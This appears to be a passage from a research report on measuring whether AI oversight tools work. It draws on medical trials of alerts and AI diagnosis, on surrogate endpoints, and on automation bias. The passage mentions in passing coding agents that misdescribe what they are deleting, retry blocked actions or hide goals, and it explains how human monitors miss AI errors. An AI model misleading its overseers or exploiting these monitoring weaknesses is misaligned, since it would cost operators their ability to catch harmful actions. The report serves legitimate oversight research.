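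The results for each class of drug show that a larger change in prescribing doesn't always bring a larger benefit to patients. Alerts had the largest effect on a group of blood-pressure drugs, which prescribers stopped for 71% of patients with alerts and 62% without them, but those patients did no better. Patients on proton pump inhibitors, which reduce stomach acid, did better with alerts (27% had the combined outcome, compared with 31% without them), even though prescribers stopped these drugs for only 22% of patients instead of 17%. The researchers used mediation analysis, which estimates how much of an effect passes through a particular step, and attributed 10.7% of the benefit to stopping the drug (interval 2.9% to 44.7%). Prentice's criterion requires 100%. If the benefit is real, most of it had another cause, perhaps that the alert prompted better care in general.

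Expert human advice also changed care without improving outcomes. In *Early, Individualized Recommendations for Hospitalized Patients With Acute Kidney Injury*, Aklilu, Menez and colleagues had a physician and a pharmacist write recommendations for 4,003 patients, but delivered them for only half. Clinicians carried out 33.8% of the recommendations they received. In the control group, clinicians did 24.3% of what was recommended without seeing the advice. The combined outcome was no better with advice (19.8%) than without it (18.4%). Researchers who study AI oversight could copy this design by generating an explanation for every case and showing it to half of the overseers. In China, Li, Wu and colleagues (2024) found in *Automated Electronic Alert for the Care and Outcomes of Adults* that an alert with a set of care instructions changed the treatment of 2,208 patients but did not improve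 their outcomes.

*Electronic Alert Systems for Patients With Acute Kidney Injury* (Chen, Lee and colleagues, 2024) pooled 13 studies, only six of them randomised, with 41,837 patients in total. Patients with alerts saw a kidney specialist 45% more often and received fewer of the painkillers that can damage the kidneys. Their risk of death was 0.96 times that of patients without alerts (interval 0.89 to 1.03). They also had dialysis 16% more often, which is hard to interpret. The Yale trials counted dialysis as a bad outcome, but a doctor who knows about an injury sooner may start dialysis sooner for a patient who needs it. The number of agent actions that overseers block is similarly ambiguous, because it rises both when overseers catch more faults and when they stop more legitimate work.

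### Polyps and cancer

In a colonoscopy, a doctor uses a camera to look for polyps in the bowel. Some polyps are adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. The adenoma detection rate is the share of examinations in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma. Computer-aided detection software, which marks suspected polyps on the screen, clearly raises this rate. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026) describes two trials that measured the detection rate but not cancer. The rate rose from 40.4% to 54.8% in a trial with 685 patients, and from 20.3% to 29.1% in one with 1,058 patients.

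More trials of the same kind have not answered the question. By 2025, an American Gastroenterological Association (AGA) panel had 44 trials with more than 30,000 people, in which software raised the detection rate from 37.4% to 44.8%. According to Patient Care Online's *AGA Issues Guideline on AI Technology in Colonoscopy*, most of the improvement came from tiny polyps that rarely become cancer. Detection of advanced growths rose by two percentage points. AGA's *Use of computer-aided detection systems (CADe) in colonoscopy* calls the detection rate "an important surrogate outcome" but rates the evidence on cancer cases and deaths as very uncertain. The panel made no recommendation for or against the software.

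A second panel worked with the AGA on the same evidence review and wrote its own guideline for the medical journal BMJ. *Computer aided detection and diagnosis of polyps in adult patients undergoing colonoscopy* (2025) recommended against the software (The Hospitalist, 2025). Some European specialists weakly favour the software because it might prevent a few cancers. These groups disagree about whether a small and uncertain reduction in cancer is worth the extra procedures and follow-up examinations, not about whether the software finds more adenomas. The AGA planned to revisit its guideline within one to two years, as studies link detection to patients' outcomes.

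The detection rate is the main quality indicator for cancer prevention in colonoscopy, and it makes sense for comparing doctors. A doctor who finds more adenomas is probably looking more carefully, and so probably misses fewer dangerous ones. But software can raise the rate by pointing out tiny growths, so a rate of 50% with software may not mean the same protection as a rate of 50% without it. If it doesn't, Prentice's equation fails. The software may also have effects that its trials do not capture. Sánchez cites a before-and-after study in which the detection rate in examinations without the software fell from 28.4% before doctors began using it routinely to 22.4% afterwards. That study was not randomised, so something else may have changed in the meantime.

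### Breast cancers that screening missed

Between April 2021 and December 2022, the Swedish MASAI trial randomised 105,934 women who came for breast screening. In the control group, two radiologists read each X-ray. In the other group, AI decided whether an X-ray needed one reader or two, and marked suspicious areas. According to Sánchez's summary of the early results, screening found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 5.0 without, and radiologists had 44% less reading to do in the AI group.

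Extra detection is only useful if the extra cancers would have caused harm. Some cancers grow so slowly that they never would have, and finding them, called overdiagnosis, exposes women to unnecessary treatment. The researchers therefore chose interval cancers as their main endpoint. These are cancers that screening misses and that are found before the next screening, or within two years of a woman's last one. If AI finds dangerous cancers earlier, there should be fewer interval cancers.

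Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026), in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*, reported 1.55 interval cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without, a ratio of 0.88 (confidence interval 0.65 to 1.18). Their non-inferiority trial tested whether screening with AI was at most slightly worse than screening without it, and they had decided to tolerate an increase of up to 20%. The trial succeeded because the upper end of the confidence interval, 1.18, was below 1.20, but it did not show that AI reduces interval cancers. Diagnostic Imaging (2026) listed a reduction as one of its takeaways, although the same article quotes the researchers as saying that the trial was too small to show one.

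The study also reported that sensitivity, the share of all known cancers that screening found, was higher with AI (80.5%) than without it (73.8%). Overdiagnosis also raises sensitivity, so these figures need careful interpretation. If AI had found its additional cancers but the rate of interval cancers had stayed at 1.76, sensitivity would still have reached about 78%. Extra detection alone therefore accounts for roughly two-thirds of the improvement.

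Screening with AI found 1.4 more cancers per 1,000 women, but interval cancers fell by only 0.2 per 1,000, so most of the additional cancers would probably not have come to light before the next screening. They could be cancers that doctors are now treating earlier, or cancers that would never have caused harm. An expert panel's position paper, *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*, favours the first explanation because most of the extra tumours were small, invasive and had not spread to the lymph nodes. That is reasonable evidence but not conclusive, since some invasive tumours also grow very slowly. None of the trial's three analyses measured overdiagnosis or deaths from breast cancer.

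Even so, the case for AI is stronger in breast screening than in colonoscopy. The MASAI researchers followed up the cancers that screening had missed, and found no sign that the lighter workload let more dangerous cancers through.

### A ladder of endpoints for AI oversight

Studies of AI oversight can use a similar range of endpoints, from opinions about a tool to the harm it prevents. For a tool that explains a coding agent's requests to the developer who approves them, the ladder could look like this:

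| Endpoint | How to measure it | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Satisfaction and trust | Developers rate the explanations | A fluent but false explanation can earn high ratings |
| Ability to predict the model | Developers guess what the agent will do next | They may predict an action correctly without seeing that it is harmful |
| Accuracy on test cases | Developers approve or block actions that researchers have already judged | Developers may be more alert than at work, and faults more common |
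| Faults caught in real work | Researchers count the confirmed faults that developers stop | Trivial faults raise the count, and nobody counts the faults that slip through |
| Harm prevented | Researchers compare lost data, outages and other damage with and without the tool | Serious harm is so rare that most trials would find no clear difference |

The adenoma detection rate corresponds to faults caught in real work, and has the same weakness. A tool could score well on that endpoint by flagging every untidy line of code. A measure modelled on interval cancers would be better. Researchers could count the serious faults that come to light in the actions developers approved, within, say, three months of approval. They would have to define a serious fault in advance and search equally hard for faults in both groups.

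*Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading in Evaluating Explainable AI Systems* (Buçinca, Lin and colleagues, 2020) compared three of these endpoints. The real decision was to judge from photographs of meals how much of the content was fat, with help from an AI that explained its answers either with similar examples or with a list of the ingredients it had recognised. In one online experiment, people predicted what the AI would answer, which is a proxy task, an artificial substitute for the real decision. In another, they made the decision themselves.

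Results on the proxy task did not predict results on the decision task. People's trust and preferences also did not predict how well they decided, even when the researchers measured both in the same experiment. A researcher therefore cannot assume that an explanation will improve decisions just because it makes a model predictable or because people trust or prefer it. These experiments covered one everyday task and two kinds of explanation, so they don't show how often such surrogates fail. In auditing games, too, some tools looked informative but did not help investigators.

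### Counting positive results in medical imaging

*Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* (Ud Din, Kemna et al., 2026) reviewed 51 studies in which clinicians assessed explanations of an AI's output on medical images. Among the studies that measured each endpoint directly, 24 of 33 reported that explanations raised trust, 23 of 34 that they improved diagnostic performance, and 20 of 22 that clinicians found them useful. Only six studies directly tested safety, for example by including cases in which the AI was wrong, and two of them found a benefit.

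The similar figures for trust and performance can't show that trust is a good surrogate for performance, because different sets of studies measured the two, and even in a study that measured both, one may have risen without the other. In one study of breast cancer diagnosis with 28 clinicians, more detailed explanations left trust unchanged and lowered accuracy. A useful analysis would take all studies that measured both endpoints and check whether those with larger increases in trust also had larger increases in performance.

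The 23 positive results on performance also overstate the effect of explanations, because Ud Din and colleagues counted improvements over no AI at all as well as improvements over an AI that gave no explanation. In one of their examples, 35 neurosurgeons reading brain scans were right 82.5% of the time alone, 87.7% with an AI, and 88.5% with an AI and its explanations. The review lists the rise from 82.5% to 88.5% as a positive effect, but only the rise from 87.7% to 88.5% concerns explanations, and that could easily be due to chance.

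A count also leaves out the size of each effect and the quality of each study. Another positive result was an improvement from 78.8% to 80.9%. About two-thirds of the 51 studies had ten or fewer clinicians. The reviewers rated about 60% of all the studies at high risk of bias, partly because many were small. Small studies can miss real effects, and journals may be less likely to publish them when they find no effect.

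Most of the evidence also comes from measures far removed from patient outcomes. In 21 of the 51 studies, a few specialists checked the explanations by eye or clinicians filled in a questionnaire, and nobody measured whether diagnoses changed. Clinicians' self-reports can be wrong even about their own understanding. In a study of 27 ophthalmologists, many thought they understood an AI's output better than they did. Four studies took place in real or nearly real care. In one, 45 emergency physicians did not change their diagnoses when an AI showed them heat maps on chest X-rays. In another, across three centres, diagnoses improved. No study measured whether patients were better off.

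### The case for surrogates

Researchers who accepted only outcome endpoints would learn very little about AI oversight, and slowly. Suppose that one agent action in 10,000 is seriously harmful and that a tool halves the share of these that overseers miss, from 50% to 25%. A trial on ordinary work would need about 940,000 actions in each group to have an 80% chance of a statistically clear result. A trial that showed overseers only harmful actions would need about 60 in each group. Both figures assume that decisions are independent, so real trials would need more.

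Medical trials also need large samples to measure effects on rare outcomes. MASAI had over 105,000 participants but only about 175 interval cancers, too few to tell whether AI reduces them. *Early Nephrology Consultation and Acute Kidney Injury in Hospitalized Patients* (Churpek, Fatima and colleagues, 2026) tested whether it helps to use a machine-learning risk score to send a kidney specialist to patients before an injury begins. The trial randomised 180 patients and measured creatinine, a waste product that builds up in the blood when the kidneys fail. The visits did not reduce it. The sample was large enough to give a useful answer about creatinine, but only five patients needed dialysis, so the trial provided almost no information about whether the visits affected the need for it.

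Surrogate endpoints also give results sooner. The MASAI results on interval cancers appeared more than three years after the last woman joined the trial. An AI company may replace its model several times in that period. A team choosing between ten versions of an explanation needs an answer within days, which only a surrogate can provide.

Surrogates are also better for ruling tools out than for proving that they work. If overseers make the same decisions with an explanation as without it, the explanation can hardly prevent harm through those decisions. Kwan and colleagues used this reasoning when they chose clinicians' behaviour as their main endpoint, since the software's immediate purpose is to change that behaviour. They add that the value of such a change depends on how closely the behaviour is tied to patients' health. A small increase in vaccination is valuable because vaccines are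 known to work, whereas many other recommendations are less closely linked to health.

Ud Din and colleagues want guidance that ties the endpoint to the stage of development. Opinion surveys would be enough while developers are learning what users need, but developers would need experiments that measure accuracy before deployment and trials in real care before a regulator's approval. This approach seems sensible for AI oversight too, provided that nobody cites the surveys as evidence for deployment.

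### When a surrogate is acceptable

A surrogate is most trustworthy when few things can go wrong between it and the outcome. AI oversight sometimes has fewer such steps than medicine. Stopping a drug may not protect a patient's kidney, but an overseer who blocks an agent from deleting a database has prevented the deletion, at least until the agent tries again. For decisions like this, accuracy on test cases is a good surrogate if overseers behave in the test as they do at work. Accuracy is a much weaker surrogate when an auditor reports a suspected hidden goal, because the report prevents harm only if the company confirms the problem and fixes it.

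Researchers also need to measure the other ways a tool could affect the outcome. For an explanation tool, these include the time it takes, the legitimate actions that overseers block, and the checks they stop making because they have an explanation to read. A study that records only accuracy will miss even these obvious side effects, though nobody can list every side effect in advance, as the unexplained deaths in the kidney trial show.

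Past evidence helps if it comes from comparable tools. The best evidence would be a series of trials that measured both endpoints and found that tools with a larger effect on the surrogate also had a larger effect on the outcome. AI oversight has no such series yet. Researchers could start with endpoints that are easier to measure, by testing whether improvements on prepared cases predict how many faults the same overseers catch at work. They would need to repeat the check for each new kind of tool, because results with heat maps are weak evidence about written summaries of a model's activations.

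Developers should not tune a tool to the same surrogate that evaluators will later use to judge it. If they select explanations for high ratings, they will tend to get persuasive explanations, and the ratings will lose whatever connection they had with good decisions. A company can use ratings during development and reserve a different endpoint for the final evaluation, such as accuracy on cases the developers have never seen.

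Finally, whether a surrogate is enough depends on the stakes. It is enough for choosing between two layouts of an explanation, where a mistake does little harm and is easy to reverse. A company that wants to remove another safeguard because its overseers now have a better tool should follow the MASAI researchers by naming the outcome endpoint before the trial begins, reporting the surrogate when it is ready, and continuing to count the failures its overseers miss.

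## Including cases where the AI is wrong: automation bias

An overseer can only prevent harm when the AI has made a mistake. So whatever endpoint researchers choose, they need to see what overseers do when the AI's output is wrong. The main danger is automation bias, the tendency to follow automated advice too readily.

Automation bias leads to two kinds of error. In a commission error, a person acts on wrong advice, as when a doctor withholds a safe drug because of a false warning. In an omission error, a person misses a problem because the system did not flag it, as when a doctor prescribes a dangerous drug because no warning appeared. Developers who approve an agent's actions can make both errors. They may allow a deletion because the agent wrongly describes a folder as unused, or overlook a risky command because a monitoring tool didn't highlight it.

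Lyell, Magrabi and colleagues (2017), in *Automation bias in electronic prescribing*, measured both kinds of error in 120 students in the last two years of medical school. Each student prescribed drugs for nine fictional patients on a simulated computer system, and each patient's list included one drug that was unsafe for that patient. For three patients, the students had no warning software. For another three, the software correctly warned about the unsafe drug. For the remaining three, it failed to warn about the unsafe drug and falsely warned about a safe one.

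| Software | Student missed the unsafe drug | Student withheld the safe drug |
|---|---|---|
| None | 49.1% | 7.4% |
| Correct warnings | 8.3% | 5.3% |
| Wrong warnings | 77.8% | 64.3% |

Students missed the unsafe drug more often with software that failed to flag it than with no software, so they seem to have taken the lack of a warning as reassurance. Yet the researchers had told them that the warnings were occasionally wrong and that they should always check the built-in drug reference. Students may have been more likely to follow the false warnings because they had to give a reason for overriding a warning but not for obeying it.

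### Proposed causes

The simplest explanation for automation bias is that people who get automated advice look at less of the other evidence. But Lyell and colleagues cite experiments in which some participants looked at everything they needed and still followed the wrong advice, which is called "looking but not seeing". A tool that makes the evidence easier to find may help an overseer who would otherwise not look for it, but it will do little for one who looks without taking it in.

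Attention probably plays a part in both. *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010), a review of earlier experiments, links automation bias to complacency, or failing to check an automated system often enough. Complacency occurs when several tasks compete for a person's attention, and it affects experts as well as novices. But heavy workload can't be the whole cause. Wrong warnings misled the medical students even though they had only one main task, and neither interruptions nor more complicated patients clearly changed how often this happened.

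People may also defer no more to machines than to other people. Sánchez describes an experiment in which the same wrong advice harmed doctors' diagnoses about equally whether it supposedly came from an AI or a human expert. *Automation Bias and the Principles of Judicial Review* summarises three studies by Alon-Barkat and Busuioc, in which participants were no more likely to follow a numerical prediction from an algorithm than one from a human expert, and the civil servants in the third study were less likely to. If automation bias is mostly a general habit of taking advice, telling overseers that the advice comes from a machine will not correct it.

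### Why a study needs AI errors

A study with few AI errors can make a harmful explanation look useful. Suppose an AI is right in 95 of 100 cases. Without explanations, overseers accept 90% of its right answers and reject 60% of its wrong ones, so they decide correctly in 88.5% of cases. Explanations make them trust the AI more, so they accept 95% of its right answers but reject only 30% of its wrong ones. Their overall accuracy rises to 91.75%, although they catch half as many mistakes.

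If the AI were wrong in half of the cases, the same change in behaviour would lower overall accuracy from 75% to 62.5%. The explanation affects overseers the same way in both studies, and only the mix of cases differs. Researchers should therefore report overseers' accuracy separately for right and wrong AI output, and include enough wrong output to estimate the second figure. An overseer who judges 40 cases from an AI with a 5% error rate will see only two mistakes on average, which is too few to estimate reliably how well that overseer catches them.

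### Radiologists and wrong suggestions

Dratsch, Chen and colleagues ran a well-known experiment on wrong AI advice, described in *Automation Bias in Mammography*. They asked 27 radiologists to read 50 breast X-rays and rate each one on BI-RADS, the standard scale of how suspicious an image looks. The radiologists believed an AI was suggesting a category, but the researchers had chosen the suggestions. The first ten were correct, which gave the radiologists reason to trust the system. Twelve of the next 40 were wrong.

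| Radiologists | Rated correctly, suggestion right | Rated correctly, suggestion wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The three groups did about equally well when the suggestions were correct. A study with only correct suggestions would have found almost no difference between beginners and veterans, and would have missed that veterans were more than twice as likely as beginners to get the rating right when the suggestion was wrong. Inexperienced radiologists were also the most likely to follow suggestions that overstated how suspicious an image was.

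These percentages don't measure how much harm the wrong suggestions did, because, as Diagnostic Imaging notes, the researchers did not compare the results with radiologists reading without AI. Correct suggestions presumably helped, so the radiologists would probably have rated fewer than 80% of the images correctly on their own. In that case, the wrong suggestions lowered the inexperienced radiologists' accuracy by less than the 60-point gap. Sánchez adds that the suggestions were wrong far more often than those of systems in clinical use, and that the ratings had no consequences for patients.

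*Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* provides the missing comparison for another task. Nine readers looked for aneurysms, which are bulges in an artery, on 20 brain scans, once with AI and once without. In some scans, the AI marked a harmless variation as an aneurysm. Inexperienced readers rated these scans as unremarkable in 19 of 30 readings without AI but in only 7 of 30 with it. The number fell from 18 to 14 among moderately experienced readers and stayed at 19 among very experienced readers. Experience seems to protect people against wrong advice in both studies, but the very experienced radiologists who read breast X-rays were still often misled. The aneurysm study had too few readers to show that experts are immune.

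Experts also make omission errors. In an eye-tracking study that Sánchez describes, ten readers from the British breast-screening programme examined 60 cases with and without AI prompts. For cancers that the AI had missed, their median sensitivity fell from 71% without AI to 39% with it. Similarly, if a tool highlights the lines of a coding agent's work that it classifies as dangerous, overseers may read the other lines less carefully and miss faults in them. A study of such a tool needs to include some faults that the tool does not highlight.

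### An explanation that reveals the mistake

None of these studies tested whether an explanation can protect people against wrong advice. Sarah Jabbour and colleagues tested this in a randomised study published in 2023 and described in the University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*. The participants were 457 hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 US states. They read vignettes (short case descriptions) of patients with acute respiratory failure, which included symptoms, test results and a chest X-ray. For each patient, they judged whether pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease was a cause.

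Each clinician first judged two patients without AI, and average accuracy was 73.0%. For the next six patients, an AI rated how likely each condition was. The researchers randomly assigned 231 clinicians to see only these ratings and 226 to also see a heat map of the areas of the X-ray that had influenced the AI. For three of the six patients, the ratings came from a standard, reasonably accurate model, and for the other three, from a model trained to be biased. One such model rated pneumonia as very likely in any patient aged 80 or over.

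The heat maps should have exposed the bias. For the model that relied on age, they highlighted irrelevant features such as low bone density. Jabbour told The Hospitalist that the team had expected clinicians to notice this and stop relying on the ratings. The changes from the 73.0% baseline, in percentage points with 95% confidence intervals, were:

| AI model | Ratings only | Ratings and heat map |
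|---|---|---|
| Standard | +2.9 (0.5 to 5.2) | +4.4 (2.0 to 6.9) |
| Biased | −11.3 (−15.5 to −7.2) | −9.1 (−13.2 to −4.9) |

Biased ratings reduced clinicians' accuracy much more than standard ratings improved it, mainly because clinicians more often diagnosed conditions that patients did not have. With biased ratings, clinicians who saw heat maps were 2.3 percentage points more accurate than those who did not, but the interval (−2.7 to 7.2) includes both a slight harm and a useful benefit. The heat maps clearly did not restore most of the lost accuracy.

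Jabbour's account is that clinicians have to understand both the AI's explanation and what it implies. A machine-learning researcher would recognise a heat map over the bones as a sign that the model had learned a shortcut, but a clinician might assume that the AI had found something meaningful there. The participants were clinicians who decide on treatment, and other specialists might have understood the heat maps better. The study was also an online survey, so participants were not caring for real patients when they answered.

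### When help turns to harm

We can use Jabbour's estimates to illustrate how often advice can be biased before it does more harm than good. Let *g* be the gain in accuracy from standard ratings, *l* the loss from biased ones and *p* the share of patients with biased ratings. The average change in accuracy is (1 − *p*)*g* − *pl*, which is zero when *p* = *g* / (*g* + *l*).

Without heat maps, *p* is 2.9 / (2.9 + 11.3), or about 20%. With them, it is 4.4 / (4.4 + 9.1), or about 33%. If these figures were exact, an AI that gave biased ratings for a quarter of patients would lower clinicians' accuracy without heat maps and raise it with them.

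Both thresholds are imprecise. Using the least and most favourable ends of the confidence intervals, the first could be anywhere from 3% to 42% and the second from 13% to 58%. These ranges are wider than proper confidence intervals would be, because they combine extreme values, but they overlap enough that the two thresholds may not differ. The baseline patients always came first, so practice or tiredness could have affected every comparison with the baseline.

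The calculation also assumes that clinicians would respond to biased ratings in the same way however common they were. But clinicians might learn to distrust the AI if they saw biased ratings in every third patient, and might stop checking if they saw them only once a year. The calculation also counts all mistakes equally, although missing heart failure may be more dangerous than prescribing unnecessary antibiotics. And *p* is not the AI's error rate, because the standard model could be wrong too.

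### Where doctors looked

An explanation can expose a mistake only if the overseer pays attention to it. In *Eye tracking insights into physician behaviour*, Nagendran, Festor and colleagues (2024) put 19 intensive-care doctors in a simulated ward with a mannequin, a nurse played by a researcher and a screen for AI advice. The doctors wore glasses that recorded where they looked. After examining the mannequin, each doctor chose doses of fluid and of a drug that raises blood pressure. The screen then showed a safe or unsafe recommendation with four kinds of explanation, and the doctor could change the doses.

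Doctors looked at the AI screen more when the advice was unsafe, averaging 962 fixations (moments when the eyes rest on something) compared with 704 when it was safe. Nearly all of the extra fixations were on the recommendation. The explanations averaged 94 fixations with unsafe advice and 75 with safe advice. That difference could be due to chance, but the sample was too small to rule out a modest increase. The doctors apparently noticed from their own knowledge that something was wrong and did not turn to the explanations to find out what. Their ratings of how useful each explanation was also did not match how much they had looked at it, which is another reason not to rely on ratings.

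### Doctors with wrong advice from a language model

Unlike the systems in these experiments, language models give advice in fluent prose, which may make a mistake sound convincing. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomised trial with 44 doctors in Pakistan in the summer of 2025. All had completed a 20-hour course on language models that included how to evaluate their output critically. Each had 75 minutes to diagnose six fictional patients and could consult recommendations from GPT-4o as well as ordinary medical sources. Half the doctors received the model's unmodified recommendations. For the other half, the researchers inserted serious mistakes into the recommendations for three of the six patients.

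Three physicians who did not know which group each doctor was in scored the doctors' reasoning. The average score was 84.9% with unmodified recommendations and 73.3% with flawed ones. After statistical adjustment, the difference was 14.0 percentage points (confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). The doctors' first-choice diagnosis was correct in 90.5% of cases with unmodified recommendations and 76.1% with flawed ones.

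The second group's average includes three patients for whom the advice was sound. If the mistakes affected only the other three, the loss for those patients was about 28 points. The effect on doctors who read a flawed recommendation may have been even larger, because only about 70% of participants in each group consulted ChatGPT, according to NEJM Clinician.

The model's age hardly matters because the researchers wrote the mistakes, although a newer model would make fewer mistakes of its own and doctors might trust it more. A greater weakness is that no group worked without AI, so the trial doesn't show whether doctors given partly flawed advice did worse than they would have done alone.

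Researchers also need to decide what counts as automation bias. *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, a simulation study of breast imaging, counts every trainee answer that matches the AI's wrong suggestion. This measure is easy to apply but overcounts, because some trainees would have made the same mistake without AI. Researchers can correct for this by showing the same cases to a group without AI, or by recording each person's answer before and after the advice. Lyell and colleagues describe an experiment that used the second method, in which family doctors changed correct prescriptions to incorrect ones after seeing wrong advice.

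### Explanations and agreement

Research on AI explanations had found similar problems before the Jabbour study. In 2021, Bansal and colleagues tested explanations on people who judged whether reviews were positive or negative and answered questions from a law-school entrance test. The explanations made people more likely to accept the AI's answer whether it was right or wrong.

In the same year, Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues asked people to estimate the prices of New York apartments with the help of a simple model. Some participants could see exactly how the model calculated a price, and others saw only the result. When the model got the price of an unusual apartment badly wrong, participants who could see the calculation were less able to notice and correct the mistake. The researchers suspected that the extra information had overloaded them.

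Transparency doesn't always have this effect. In *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use* (2024), participants chose the best uncrewed vehicle for a mission with help from an automated adviser. More information about the adviser made people more accurate in deciding when to follow it, but showing its confidence did not. According to the same paper, transparency can also make people more inclined to agree with advice in general. Both effects can occur together, which is another reason to report results separately for right and wrong advice.

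### Forced reflection and deciding first

Some designers try to prevent automation bias with cognitive forcing functions, which make people think before they accept advice. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) traces them to medicine and aviation, where checklists and "diagnostic time-outs" serve the same purpose. An AI system might require the overseer to answer before seeing its advice, wait for the advice, or ask for it.

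*To Trust or to Think* (2021) found that forcing functions of this kind significantly reduced over-reliance compared with ordinary explanations, but people tended to like and trust the systems less. The benefit was greatest for people who enjoy demanding mental work. If a company let its developers choose the interface, they would probably choose the one they found least annoying, and the developers who most need help might benefit least from forcing functions.

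Answering first has an additional advantage for researchers because it shows how far the advice moved each person. Nagendran and colleagues used a standard measure of this:

influence = (final answer − first answer) / (advice − first answer)

If a doctor first chooses 100 millilitres of fluid an hour, the AI recommends 300 and the doctor settles on 150, the influence of the advice is 50/200, or 0.25. A value of 0 means the doctor ignored the advice, and 1 means they adopted it completely. A good explanation would raise the influence of safe advice and lower that of unsafe advice.

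But people who answer before seeing the AI's output may stick to their first answer and reject good advice. If overseers at work will see the output immediately, the study should show it immediately too, and use a separate group without AI to measure how people decide alone.

Some clinical software, like that in the medical students' experiment, requires a reason for overriding an alert but not for accepting it. This makes it harder to reject advice than to accept it, which may help if the advice is nearly always right but encourages over-reliance when it is wrong. When an agent asks to delete a database, a designer could have the interface ask the developer for a short reason whether they approve or refuse.

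### Training

The 2010 review concluded that neither training nor instructions can prevent automation bias, and that simple practice does not overcome complacency. The newer studies are consistent with this but don't prove it. Lyell and colleagues' students made many errors despite clear instructions to check every warning. In the Pakistani trial, wrong advice misled doctors who had taken a course on the subject. But all the doctors in that trial were trained, so, as Sánchez points out, it cannot show whether the course reduced the effect or made no difference. A trial could test this by giving the course to a randomly chosen half of the doctors before all of them receive flawed advice.

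Dratsch has suggested other measures, according to the Radiological Society of North America (RSNA). A system could show how probable each output is, users could learn how it reasons, and hospitals could make sure that users feel accountable for their own decisions. The vehicle experiment gives some reason to doubt that showing probabilities would help, since information about confidence did not make people more accurate. The probabilities would also need to be well calibrated, because a confidently wrong AI would make the bias worse.

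### The cost in under-reliance

A remedy that makes people reject more wrong advice may also make them reject more right advice. Doctors already lose much of the benefit of good advice. In a trial Sánchez describes, 50 doctors worked on difficult diagnoses with or without GPT-4, an older OpenAI model. The median score was 76% with the model and 74% without it, a difference that could be due to chance, while the model alone scored 92%. The trial did not measure why doctors using the model scored lower than the model alone. They may have dismissed correct suggestions that contradicted their first impression, or asked the model poor questions.

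Whether a remedy does more good than harm depends on how often the AI is wrong. Suppose forced reflection lowers the share of wrong answers that overseers accept from 60% to 40%, but raises the share of right answers they reject from 5% to 10%. Overall accuracy then rises by 7.5 percentage points in a study where half of the AI's answers are wrong, but falls by 3.75 points in a workplace where only 5% are wrong. The two effects cancel out when the AI is wrong 20% of the time.

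In every 100 cases at the 5% error rate, forced reflection prevents one wrong acceptance and causes 4.75 unnecessary rejections. It is still worthwhile if a wrong acceptance does more than about five times as much harm as an unnecessary rejection. That is likely when the developer is deciding whether to let an agent delete a customer database, but unlikely when the agent would only be renaming a variable. Researchers should state the relative harm of the two errors before the study starts, so that they can't choose it to suit the result.

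### How many errors to include

Many researchers make the AI wrong in about half of the cases. The Jabbour study and the Pakistani trial did this. In *Effects of a Differential Diagnosis List of Artificial Intelligence on Differential Diagnoses*, the AI's list of ten possible diagnoses also left out the correct one for 8 of 16 patients. An even split is efficient for measuring how much more readily overseers accept right answers than wrong ones. If decisions vary about equally for right and wrong answers, the variance of the estimated difference is proportional to 1 / (*np*(1 − *p*)), where *n* is the number of cases and *p* is the share in which the AI is wrong. This is smallest when *p* is one half. A study with 5% wrong answers would need about five times as many cases as an even split for the same precision.

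The drawback is that people may behave differently when errors are common. Overseers may stop checking after approving a hundred correct actions in a row, but they have good reason to continue if they keep finding mistakes. *Reader bias in breast cancer screening related to cancer prevalence* raises a related concern that radiologists may unconsciously change how readily they call an image suspicious when a set contains more cancers than usual. Overseers are therefore likely to miss a larger share of errors when errors are rare, and a study with many errors will tend to make oversight look better than it is.

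That makes Dratsch and colleagues' result more worrying, since the radiologists followed many of the wrong suggestions even though nearly a third of those in the main set were wrong. On the other hand, researchers who invent mistakes may choose unusually misleading ones, which would make people look more gullible than they are at work. The wording of the instructions matters too. Lyell and colleagues described their warnings as highly accurate, although half of the patients with warnings had incorrect ones. Studies should tell participants what real overseers would be told about the system.

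Researchers can measure the effect of error frequency. Suppose 200 developers each review 40 agent actions. A random half see 20 harmful actions and the other half see only two. Researchers should also give an explanation tool to a random half of each group, to see whether it still helps when mistakes are rare. The first group makes 2,000 decisions on harmful actions, enough for a precise comparison of overseers with and without the tool. The second group makes only 200, but under more realistic conditions. If the last two harmful actions are the same for everyone and appear at the same points in the session, any difference in how often the two groups catch them must come from what they saw before, or from chance.

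Wherever possible, the wrong output should come from the AI itself, and the explanation should be the one the tool produces for that output. Jabbour and colleagues came close to this by training biased models. If researchers instead write a wrong answer and a matching explanation by hand, they learn how people respond to the researchers' writing. A real tool's explanation of the same mistake might be more persuasive, or it might make the mistake obvious.

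## Choosing what the overseer sees: evidence, arguments or reasoning traces

A language model's output can come with several kinds of support. When a coding agent asks to delete a folder, the developer could see evidence, such as a list of the files that refer to it, an argument, in which a model explains why nobody needs the folder any more, or the reasoning trace, which is the text the agent wrote while working out what to do. A designer can also add a verdict, such as "safe to delete", and a confidence score. In some experiments, people caught more of the AI's mistakes when they saw less of its output, so showing everything is not necessarily the safest choice.

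### Google DeepMind's fact-checking experiments

The most detailed comparison comes from *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025), by Jain, Bridgers and colleagues at Google DeepMind. They asked people to judge whether sentences by Gemini, Google's language model, were factually accurate. The 1,918 sentences came from real conversations in late 2023 and early 2024. Three specially trained raters had checked each sentence, and their majority view counted as the right answer.

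The researchers also built an AI fact-checker. It split a sentence into claims, searched the web, copied relevant quotations, reasoned about each claim and gave a verdict. They ran it 50 times on each sentence, took the most common verdict, and used the share of valid runs that agreed with it as the confidence score. The fact-checker judged 87.7% of the sentences correctly, compared with 75.1% for people who did their own research online.

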